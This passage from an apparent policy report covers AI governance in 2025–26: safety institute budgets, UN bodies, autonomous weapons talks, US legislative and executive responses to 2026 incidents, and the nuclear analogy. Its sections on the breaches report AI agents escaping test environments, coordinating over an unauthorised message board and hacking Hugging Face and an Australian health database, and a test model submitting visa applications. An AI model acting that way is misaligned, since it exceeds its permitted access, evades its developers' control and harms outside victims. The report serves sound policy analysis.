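A renamed institute may still be growing. The British one had about 30 technical staff in the spring of 2024 and, by its own account, more than 100 a year or so after the renaming. Plans published by its parent ministry, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2 per cent, the 2029–30 budget would buy about 16 per cent less than the 2025–26 one. The government was therefore planning a real-terms cut while the institute's subject was expanding quickly. It reversed the cut in October 2026, after that year's AI incidents, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million.

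The American centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its renaming therefore did not bring a cut, but its budget was already small. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to congressional budget leaders, puts the parent agency's wider AI research budget at $55 million. The think tank IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Including a government loan, the centre had about $15 million in 2026.

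Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House pandemic office was also established by law and still lost its staff when a new president did not want it.

Staffing and independence are more worrying than the budget. In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. It also had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials said the government had asked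 the centre's leaders to report informally to the White House.

Its access to companies improved over the same period. It had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent agency, NIST, still describes it as industry's main contact for testing.

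The evidence of neglect, as defined here, is fairly weak for both countries in early 2026. Britain's institute had gained staff and was due for a small funding cut. The American centre's later loss of leaders and published work counts as neglect, but its shortage of money does not, because that was a failure to build a proper institution in the first place.

The international network of safety institutes is harder to judge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says the United States has withdrawn from joint testing, making the network's coordination "increasingly nominal". The network has kept all ten members and still publishes advice on how to test models, though publishing such advice is easier than agreeing on what to do with the results.

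### The UN panel and dialogue

In 2024 the UN counted seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Chesterman notes that only the seven rich members of the G7 belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. An advisory body appointed by the secretary-general had recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and its work helped to bring both about, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). Governments endorsed the ideas in September 2024 but lacked the will and the money for anything more ambitious.

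The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 member states were invited. The panel presented its first report there. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the panel's evidence. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

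More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority also helps explain the tone in Delhi. A forum that includes every government will spend much of its time on what most governments want, and few governments have frontier companies to regulate.

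Tanner and colleagues report that the panel has a three-year remit, but that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Supporters will soon have to win a renewal. They may also face competition from the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to set up in July 2026 and which China wants to base in Shanghai. The League of Nations' health body faced similar competition from the older office in Paris.

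### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person making each decision. In 2013 a UN human rights expert called for a moratorium on them. Governments took up the subject in 2014 under an existing treaty on inhumane conventional weapons, which gave them a forum almost at once. A group of government experts has met every year since 2017. It has spent much of its time arguing over what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" would require.

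Governments' interests contributed more to the delay than definitions did. Chesterman observes that governments have tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they have become more able to use such weapons. The forum works by consensus, so any of those governments can hold up a decision. Verification would also be difficult, because a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets.

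The use of autonomous weapons in war has not produced the shock that campaigners expected. Many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathised with its defence against Russia. The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on them in 2023 and 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres repeatedly asked for a binding ban, but neither could compel the countries building the weapons to agree.

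In 2023 governments told the expert group to work out the elements of an agreement and report in 2026, but did not decide whether the agreement would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. In November 2026, 13 years after the call for a moratorium, Hickok and colleagues described the group as still discussing one.

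## AI governance after the incidents of 2026

Until mid-2026, governments were mostly acting on warnings about AI. In July, a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) broke into another company's systems, which gave officials a real event to respond to. Over the next five months, the American government reached a voluntary accord with six companies, set up a task force, and agreed with China to create a channel for AI incidents. Members of Congress wrote several bills, but none had become law by early December.

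### Mythos Preview

The change in Washington began before July. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Within days the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called the chief executives of large American banks to a meeting about the risk of cyberattacks.

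Until then, President Donald Trump's administration had treated AI rules mainly as an obstacle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this approach through a July 2025 action plan, a December 2025 executive order and advice to Congress in March 2026. By the spring of 2026, however, *Government control of AI has begun*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, said the government was "finally regulating AI model deployment — sort of". Around the start of June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

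Mythos Preview plausibly triggered this change, though it was probably not the only cause. It harmed nobody, but a list of flaws in widely used software is much easier to check than a forecast of human extinction. Cyberattacks also threaten national security, which this administration cared about far more than AI safety in general. About two months after the announcement, an executive order partially restored the government oversight that Trump had revoked in January 2025.

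### The two breaches

In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI escaped from the company's test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) takes this account from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which described the breach in September. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

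Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. An engineer's warning was similarly ignored before the Three Mile Island accident.

The breaches fall between a near miss and a disaster. The agents broke into real systems, but nobody is known to have died, and the damage was far smaller than that of Chernobyl or COVID-19. The experiments on near misses suggest that the response depends on whether people see the event as a disaster that safeguards prevented or one that almost happened. American politicians mostly took the second view. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and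 called this a sign of worse to come.

### The Security Council

The Australian disclosure came on the day the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting and argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

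The two leading AI powers disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. The meeting was a briefing, so neither country had to vote. If France had proposed a resolution with binding rules, either country could have vetoed it.

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate that month, up from five in September 2022, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The breaches can't explain most of that rise, since ChatGPT had not yet been released in September 2022 and governments had been setting up AI bodies since 2023. Many speakers were interested in fair access to the technology as well as control over it.

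On 24 November Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Chernobyl conventions took less than half that time, but their negotiators started from existing drafts on reporting and assistance. The UN has a scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI, but neither has a treaty text. The Independent Panel's call for a pandemic convention within six months is a more worrying precedent.

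### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States was more willing to deal with China alone. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed in May to talk about AI, and they met again in Washington in late September. On 26 September, three days after the Security Council meeting, both governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that they would speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

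It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place or whether officials have ever used the channel, so for now the channel counts only as an announced measure. Such measures are not always carried out. The joint warning centre in Moscow never opened, even though the agreement to create it was signed.

The AI channel can be compared with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed an agreement with technical details eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line was working ten weeks later, about ten months after the crisis. The AI channel was announced only about two months after the Hugging Face breach, but ten weeks after that September announcement, there was no sign that it was working. To match the hotline's time from crisis to operation, it would have to be working by about May 2027.

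Both ideas were older than the events that seemed to prompt them. The Americans had proposed a hotline before the Cuban crisis, and two months before the breach, Trump and Xi had already agreed to talk. The breach can't have started the talks, but it may explain why the governments chose a channel specifically for incidents. The hotline was easy to accept because neither side had to give anything up, and the same is true of the incident channel.

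The need for the new channel is less obvious, however. In October 1962 the two leaders struggled to reach each other during the crisis. The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, exposed no failure of communication between Washington and Beijing, because it involved an American company's agents and a platform with no connection to the Chinese government. The channel would be useful if an agent from one country broke into the other's military or power systems and the agent's owner wanted to explain quickly that this was an accident. It could not ensure that Beijing would believe the explanation.

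### Fast bills and no votes

Within days of the breach, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress requiring developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, connects the bill to the breach. The sponsors may have drafted some of the text before the breach, since two parties seldom agree on a new bill in a few days.

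A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out on the same day, but work on it had begun before the breach. Two of its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a draft seven weeks earlier, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on it on 4 June. The act would have required the largest developers to publish how they manage risks, pay for independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another House bill, introduced on 25 June, would have made developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

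In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for new wording on containing models in the FRONTIER Act and said he wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) attributes the proposed wording to the Hugging Face incident.

The Senate seemed close to acting in the middle of that month. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing Senate and House leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill.

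Neither effort produced a law. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of the month, Duball described an impasse.

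House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete in less than two years. He also cited a lack of consensus. Kingdon's theory does not quite account for proposals becoming obsolete, though the explanation was convenient for Johnson, who had not scheduled a vote. The IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents were still usable after one or two years because reactors and fallout had not changed. If AI proposals go out of date as quickly as Johnson said, specialists will have to keep rewriting them while they wait for a policy window.

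### A "morally binding" accord

Trump preferred agreements with the companies. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the government kept the framework private, which displeased smaller AI companies. Because the framework is private, outsiders also can't check whether anyone is following it.

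At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, give oversight staff enough authority, bring in independent auditors, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was "a start". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

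On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI.

The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice-chairs, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders told companies they would not tolerate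 late notification or failure to take responsibility. But the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what the leaders would do to a company that ignored their warning.

The September accord had no dates, but on 3 December the task force met the signatories and the White House published a timetable. By then, SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of signatories.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
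|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The July breach clearly influenced these promises. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The timetable is also quick, as auditors are due less than six months after the breach, but a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that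 the commitments remain voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

American nuclear companies also acted without legislation when they set up INPO, their own inspectorate, in the year of the Three Mile Island accident. But INPO had an insurer and a federal regulator to back up its findings, and so far the AI auditors have neither. A company that dislikes its auditor could presumably hire another one.

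### Three bills in December

By early December Congress had stronger proposals to consider than before the breach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
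|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards, tested before a company uses or releases a model |
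| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the Commerce Department's existing AI centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and require human oversight of their work. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. That would be a large responsibility for a small agency, which still had no permanent leader in November.

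The bill's sponsors referred directly to the breaches when they released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs's complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer also mentioned recent incidents. These statements are fairly good evidence that the breaches helped prompt the bill, although politicians also use recent events to promote what they already wanted.

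The clearest change since June is in how federal bills treat state laws. The first draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws for three years, and the Senate's September draft would have overridden them too. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

But the bills became more demanding as they lost Republican supporters. Obernolte, a Republican, led the original FRONTIER Act, but by December he had not joined Trahan's new version, although the two were still talking. Schiff, a Democrat, sponsors the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter. The shift may therefore show what Democrats now want rather than what Congress would pass. The Baruch Plan also became more demanding without winning over the Soviet Union, whose consent it needed.

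### Announced, adopted and working

The volume of activity makes it easy to overestimate how much governments had built by December.

| Measure | Under way before July? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to new models | Yes, under the June order | Voluntary, with unpublished terms |
| US–China incident channel | Leaders agreed in May to talk | Announced, not known to be working |
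| Companies' accord | No sign of it | Agreed, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| SI Force | No sign of it | Working, on a 120-day timetable |
| System for reporting incidents to the SI Force | A House bill of June had a similar aim | Planned |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a draft | Before Congress in revised form |
| Shutdown bill | Unclear | Introduced |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI acts | No sign of them | One introduced, one in draft |
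| Global framework | UN panel and dialogue only | Requested by the secretary-general |

None of the measures that began after July was yet a working institution by the definition used for the nuclear and epidemic cases. The accord is a set of promises with no standing body to maintain it. The SI Force is a task force, though it could become permanent, as Britain's AI taskforce did in 2023. The bills would create institutions if they passed. Britain's extra money in October strengthened an existing institution, its AI Security Institute.

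The most powerful control in operation may be the least formal. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, American companies now need the government's approval in practice before they release a frontier model, though the law does not require it. Such an arrangement can start quickly because nobody has to vote on it, but it can also end quickly, as the previous president's reporting rules did on the day Trump took office. The public also cannot tell what standards officials apply.

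Much of the response therefore adapted plans from before July. Testing, incident reporting, audits and talks with China were all on the agenda by the end of June. The breach seems to have made the proposals stronger and more numerous, and it gave legislators a reason to hurry. This fits Kingdon's account better than Baumgartner and Jones's, which allows for a sudden break with earlier proposals. The SAFE AI Act's limit on the pace of development does look like such a break, but Congress has not adopted it.

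### Why the response stopped at promises

The five questions used for earlier crises also help explain why the response was fast but weak. The breaches were visible in one sense, because each had a named victim and officials could say what had happened. But they left no ruined building or crowded hospital, and the details came out slowly. OpenAI explained in August how its agents had coordinated, and as late as 25 September Fortune reported that the agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

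The incidents of 2026 frightened powerful people more than they hurt them. Chief executives were asking for slower development and senators talked about threats to humanity, but no major power had suffered serious harm. The Australian case crossed a border, as the fallout from Chernobyl had, but a look at health statistics is far less serious than contaminated food across Western Europe. China had no known losses. The major powers therefore share only a weak version of the vulnerability that helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

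American legislators had draft legislation on audits and reporting, while diplomats had forums but no agreed draft. Congress still had not passed any such legislation by the autumn, mainly because Trump opposed it and overriding a president's veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He could make a deal with six companies without anyone else's approval, which is probably why the accord came first.

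Checking compliance is the hardest part, but the breaches suggest that some rules are easier to check than others. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers leaves a victim who may notice and complain. Australia's prime minister could disclose what had happened without OpenAI's permission, much as Swedish instruments exposed the Chernobyl accident. A dangerous model that stays inside the company leaves no such victim. Rules on reporting outside breaches should therefore be easier to enforce than limits on internal research, which would require inspectors on site. The SAFE AI Act would provide such inspectors, while the accord lets the company choose its auditor.

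Victims can also go to court without waiting for Congress. Duball reports that a group of lawyers has filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. They cite California's frontier AI law of 2025 to argue that the company can't escape responsibility by saying its agents acted on their own. If that argument succeeds, a state law that predates all of these incidents could affect companies sooner than the federal bills written in response to them.

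### After the midterm elections

Attention had not faded by December. Two of the three strong bills appeared in the first week of that month, when the SI Force also set its deadlines. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. These figures do not show how much people would give up for guardrails. Downs expected enthusiasm to fall once the necessary sacrifices became clear, and no American law has yet imposed any as a result of the breaches.

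Five months is also too short for a fair test. The rise in flood insurance purchases took nine years to disappear, and German voters were still somewhat grateful for flood relief after three years. The AI incidents were also spread over several months, with the Hugging Face breach in July, the Australian disclosure in September, the visa applications in October, and worrying discoveries about encryption by early December. Each new event may have renewed attention before it had time to fall. A year without incidents would be a better test, if one occurs.

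The chance to pass a law seemed to open in mid-September and had closed by the end of the month, though people were still very worried. The November elections then changed who would run Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI, said AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. He has an interest in saying so, but by then politicians from both parties were writing about what voters wanted on AI.

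Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to chair it. In October she published principles for an AI law that gave the federal government a role in testing models, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported. Elections open policy windows like this one on a schedule, and this time the draft proposals are recent.

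Trump is still president, though, and unless he drops his opposition, a bill would need the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto, which means winning over many Republicans. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, because those that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends. Even related scandals take up time that Congress could spend on AI legislation. In early December, members of both parties spent hours questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China.

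The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to stop a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Even if Trump signed it as early as January 2027, companies would not face most of the new rules until July 2028, two years after the breach at Hugging Face.

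## Studies of the analogy: what carries over to AI and what it implies for timing

The histories of reactors and epidemics are useful for AI governance only where the comparison holds. Researchers who have examined the comparison mostly agree on how AI differs from nuclear technology, but disagree about how much the differences matter.

### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory, and sorted the 43 she selected by the problem they address. The first group covers the early years of a powerful technology. One study looks at the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged other physicists to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb and had limited success at best. Another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, looks at Soviet spying on the American bomb project. Ord concludes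 that AI developers can't leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind, and there would be hardly any time left for it.

The second group deals with strategy between rival powers. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined a model of an arms race with a model of a patent race. They found that spending on safety could raise the overall risk, because it encouraged developers to release less mature systems sooner. The third group proposes international bodies and treaties. The fourth deals with safety rules inside one country, such as requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold, as modern nuclear regulation does. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

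She mainly argues that most of these works don't depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. They borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, use past failures as warnings, or cite bold old proposals to make bold new ones respectable. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that a country won't accept a scheme that locks in its rival's lead, which would also be true of AI even though software is very different from uranium.

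This is a good reason to read nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying any particular institution. Hatz's selection of works also somewhat favours her conclusion, because she left out those that discuss the analogy without making recommendations. An author who thought nuclear history had nothing to offer was therefore less likely to be among the 43. A failed plan can also help people imagine more options without making the next plan more likely to work.

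### Three crises and four conditions

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules for AI are close to impossible now because the main players' interests conflict. The United States has no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept outsiders examining its models and training methods. Rapid progress may therefore have to wait until a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

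To find out what a crisis can achieve, they used desk research and interviews to compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19. They chose the cases to differ in global impact and in the kind of response. From these, Chatham House concludes that a crisis is likeliest to lead to lasting reform if:

- nobody can deny what the problem is
- it harms all the major powers equally
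- it happens in a field where technical experts already have authority
- governments already have a way to coordinate.

Only the financial crisis met all the conditions. With only one clear success, nobody can tell which condition mattered, or whether some other feature of that crisis mattered more. The study also judges success inconsistently. It counts WannaCry as a partial success because Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but counts COVID-19 as a failure because the international results were poor, even though Britain also reorganised its health agencies after the pandemic.

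The condition about equal harm fits the nuclear and epidemic cases badly. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union most, everyone knew whom to blame, and governments adopted two conventions within five months. SARS mainly hit a few Asian cities and Toronto. The condition about existing ways to coordinate fits much better, since both cases had a forum and years of earlier work. Chatham House says the chapter is not a comprehensive audit of crises, and its conditions are best treated as hypotheses to test on cases outside the chapter.

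### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as an example. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* reported a similar call in September 2026. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that most versions of the proposed agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries follow them and share the benefits of AI. Some would also have inspectors check what advanced chips are used for, much as the IAEA keeps track of uranium.

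The boldest version comes from Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. He suggested an "island", a secure international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to work on superintelligence. Governments would have to find and stop such work everywhere else. The island is much closer to the authority that the UN debated in 1946, which would have run every dangerous nuclear plant itself, than to the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 and has no monopoly on anything. The IAEA's success is therefore the wrong precedent for an island.

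**AI has no equivalent of plutonium.** Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't do without. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have brought advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. People can also copy a trained model, since it is just a file.

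Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, reply that chips are much easier to control than data or algorithms, because they are physical and few companies make them. They accept that chips give off no radiation to detect and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel. But nuclear technology was also harder to control than this contrast suggests. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and although enrichment plants were scarce, Pakistan and Iraq managed to buy much of the equipment for them. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay rivals. That delay could be enough if the aim is to gain a few years to agree on rules, rather than to keep the technology from rivals permanently.

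Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is not a weapon and has many uses, most of them commercial. They add that its value to a country grows gradually as it improves, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position. They would prefer standards for each sector, set by bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization. Röhrlich offers a partial reply, which is that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses either. States had to negotiate that line, and most crises over the spread of weapons were disputes about where it was.

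Horowitz and Kahn make an exception for superintelligence, which they think could give its creator a lasting advantage, though in June 2025 they called the concept ambiguous and unproven. The exception matters much more now that some forecasters expect superintelligence soon.

**Private companies lead AI development**, whereas governments controlled most of the dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s. Private control makes treaties harder to design, though private companies also run nuclear power stations, and their governments still answer to the IAEA for the nuclear material inside. Chesterman points out that states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. The greater difficulty is that companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail.

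**Hard to detect.** Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that an AI treaty could be about as manageable to verify as nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips and experts developed the methods in advance. Negotiators could also leave out what they can't check, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty did. For example, an agreement might cover only the largest data centres. Such a limited agreement would become less useful as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

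**The IAEA has failed too.** Wasil's example is Iran, which ran a secret nuclear programme until whistleblowers exposed it. The IAEA could inspect and report but not punish, so it depended on the Security Council and national sanctions. The sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018.

Stronger inspection rights don't solve this problem. The agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can demand an inspection of any member at 12 hours' notice. It suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher action in the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the agency opened no official investigation.

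Wasil still thinks such bodies are worth having because governments trust their findings. An AI agreement would need to last only until scientists learn how to control advanced systems, which Wasil suggests might take 10, 30 or 50 years. That standard is sensible, but the examples are worrying for AI in particular because a permanent member of the Security Council weakened enforcement each time, and the two countries that lead in AI are both permanent members.

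Röhrlich argues that founding a regulator is always a claim to lead the field as well as a way to manage risk. Rivals know this, which helps explain China's plan for an AI organisation in Shanghai and American resistance to global AI governance. But this ambition also gets institutions built, as when Eisenhower wanted American leadership in civil nuclear energy and Sunak wanted a role for Britain in AI.

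### Closer to an epidemic, or to neither

In some ways AI is more like a disease than a bomb. A model can cross borders in minutes, and once its developer posts the file online, nobody can recall it, just as nobody could have recalled the coronavirus genome. An AI incident could also have a disputed origin, which Chatham House lists among the features that make a crisis least likely to produce lasting rules.

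In public health and AI, those who first learn of a problem have similar reasons to keep quiet. Peru lost trade and tourists after it reported cholera, and an AI company that reports an incident risks lawsuits and lost customers. The International Health Regulations of 2005 dealt with this by letting WHO act on unofficial reports. Chatham House suggests a similar approach for AI, with outsiders watching how systems behave in public and looking for unusual patterns, though it admits that this would give only a partial view.

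AI differs from reactors and viruses in who gains from it and how fast it changes. Companies earn more from more capable models, whereas nobody makes money from a more infectious virus. The reactors that worried Western Europe in 1986 were still much the same in 1994, when the safety convention was ready, but an AI model can be out of date within months. AI also helps develop its successors. And if banks, hospitals and food distributors all depend on a few AI providers, a single fault could stop them all at once. However, a company can shut down or repair a model that runs on its own computers, which a health ministry cannot do with a virus.

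### Build now

Some writers favour building institutions immediately. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain should use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure global guardrails against loss of control of AI, and accepts that this requires the United States and China. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people should get AI governance right soon because "we may not have many future chances". Chesterman objects to the word "we" because the governments and companies with the power to act may not want to.

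Governments have built institutions before a disaster. WHO was not created in response to an epidemic, and Britain set up its AI institute before any large AI accident. Chesterman also cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as an example of swift action, though scientists had reported the ozone hole two years earlier. But even after Hiroshima, governments would not accept the international nuclear authority proposed in 1946. This record suggests that governments could realistically set up testing bodies, emergency channels and national laws now, but that inspections inside a rival's data centres are much less realistic.

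Acting early also means acting on mistaken ideas. The 1946 plan relied on "denatured" fuel that would not have worked as intended. Chesterman mentions a 1984 American computer-crime law that, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse.

### Prepare for a crisis

Chatham House recommends drafting treaties and having bodies ready before a crisis. It proposes giving AI safety institutes formal emergency roles, and giving governments emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. China has already done some of this. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site.

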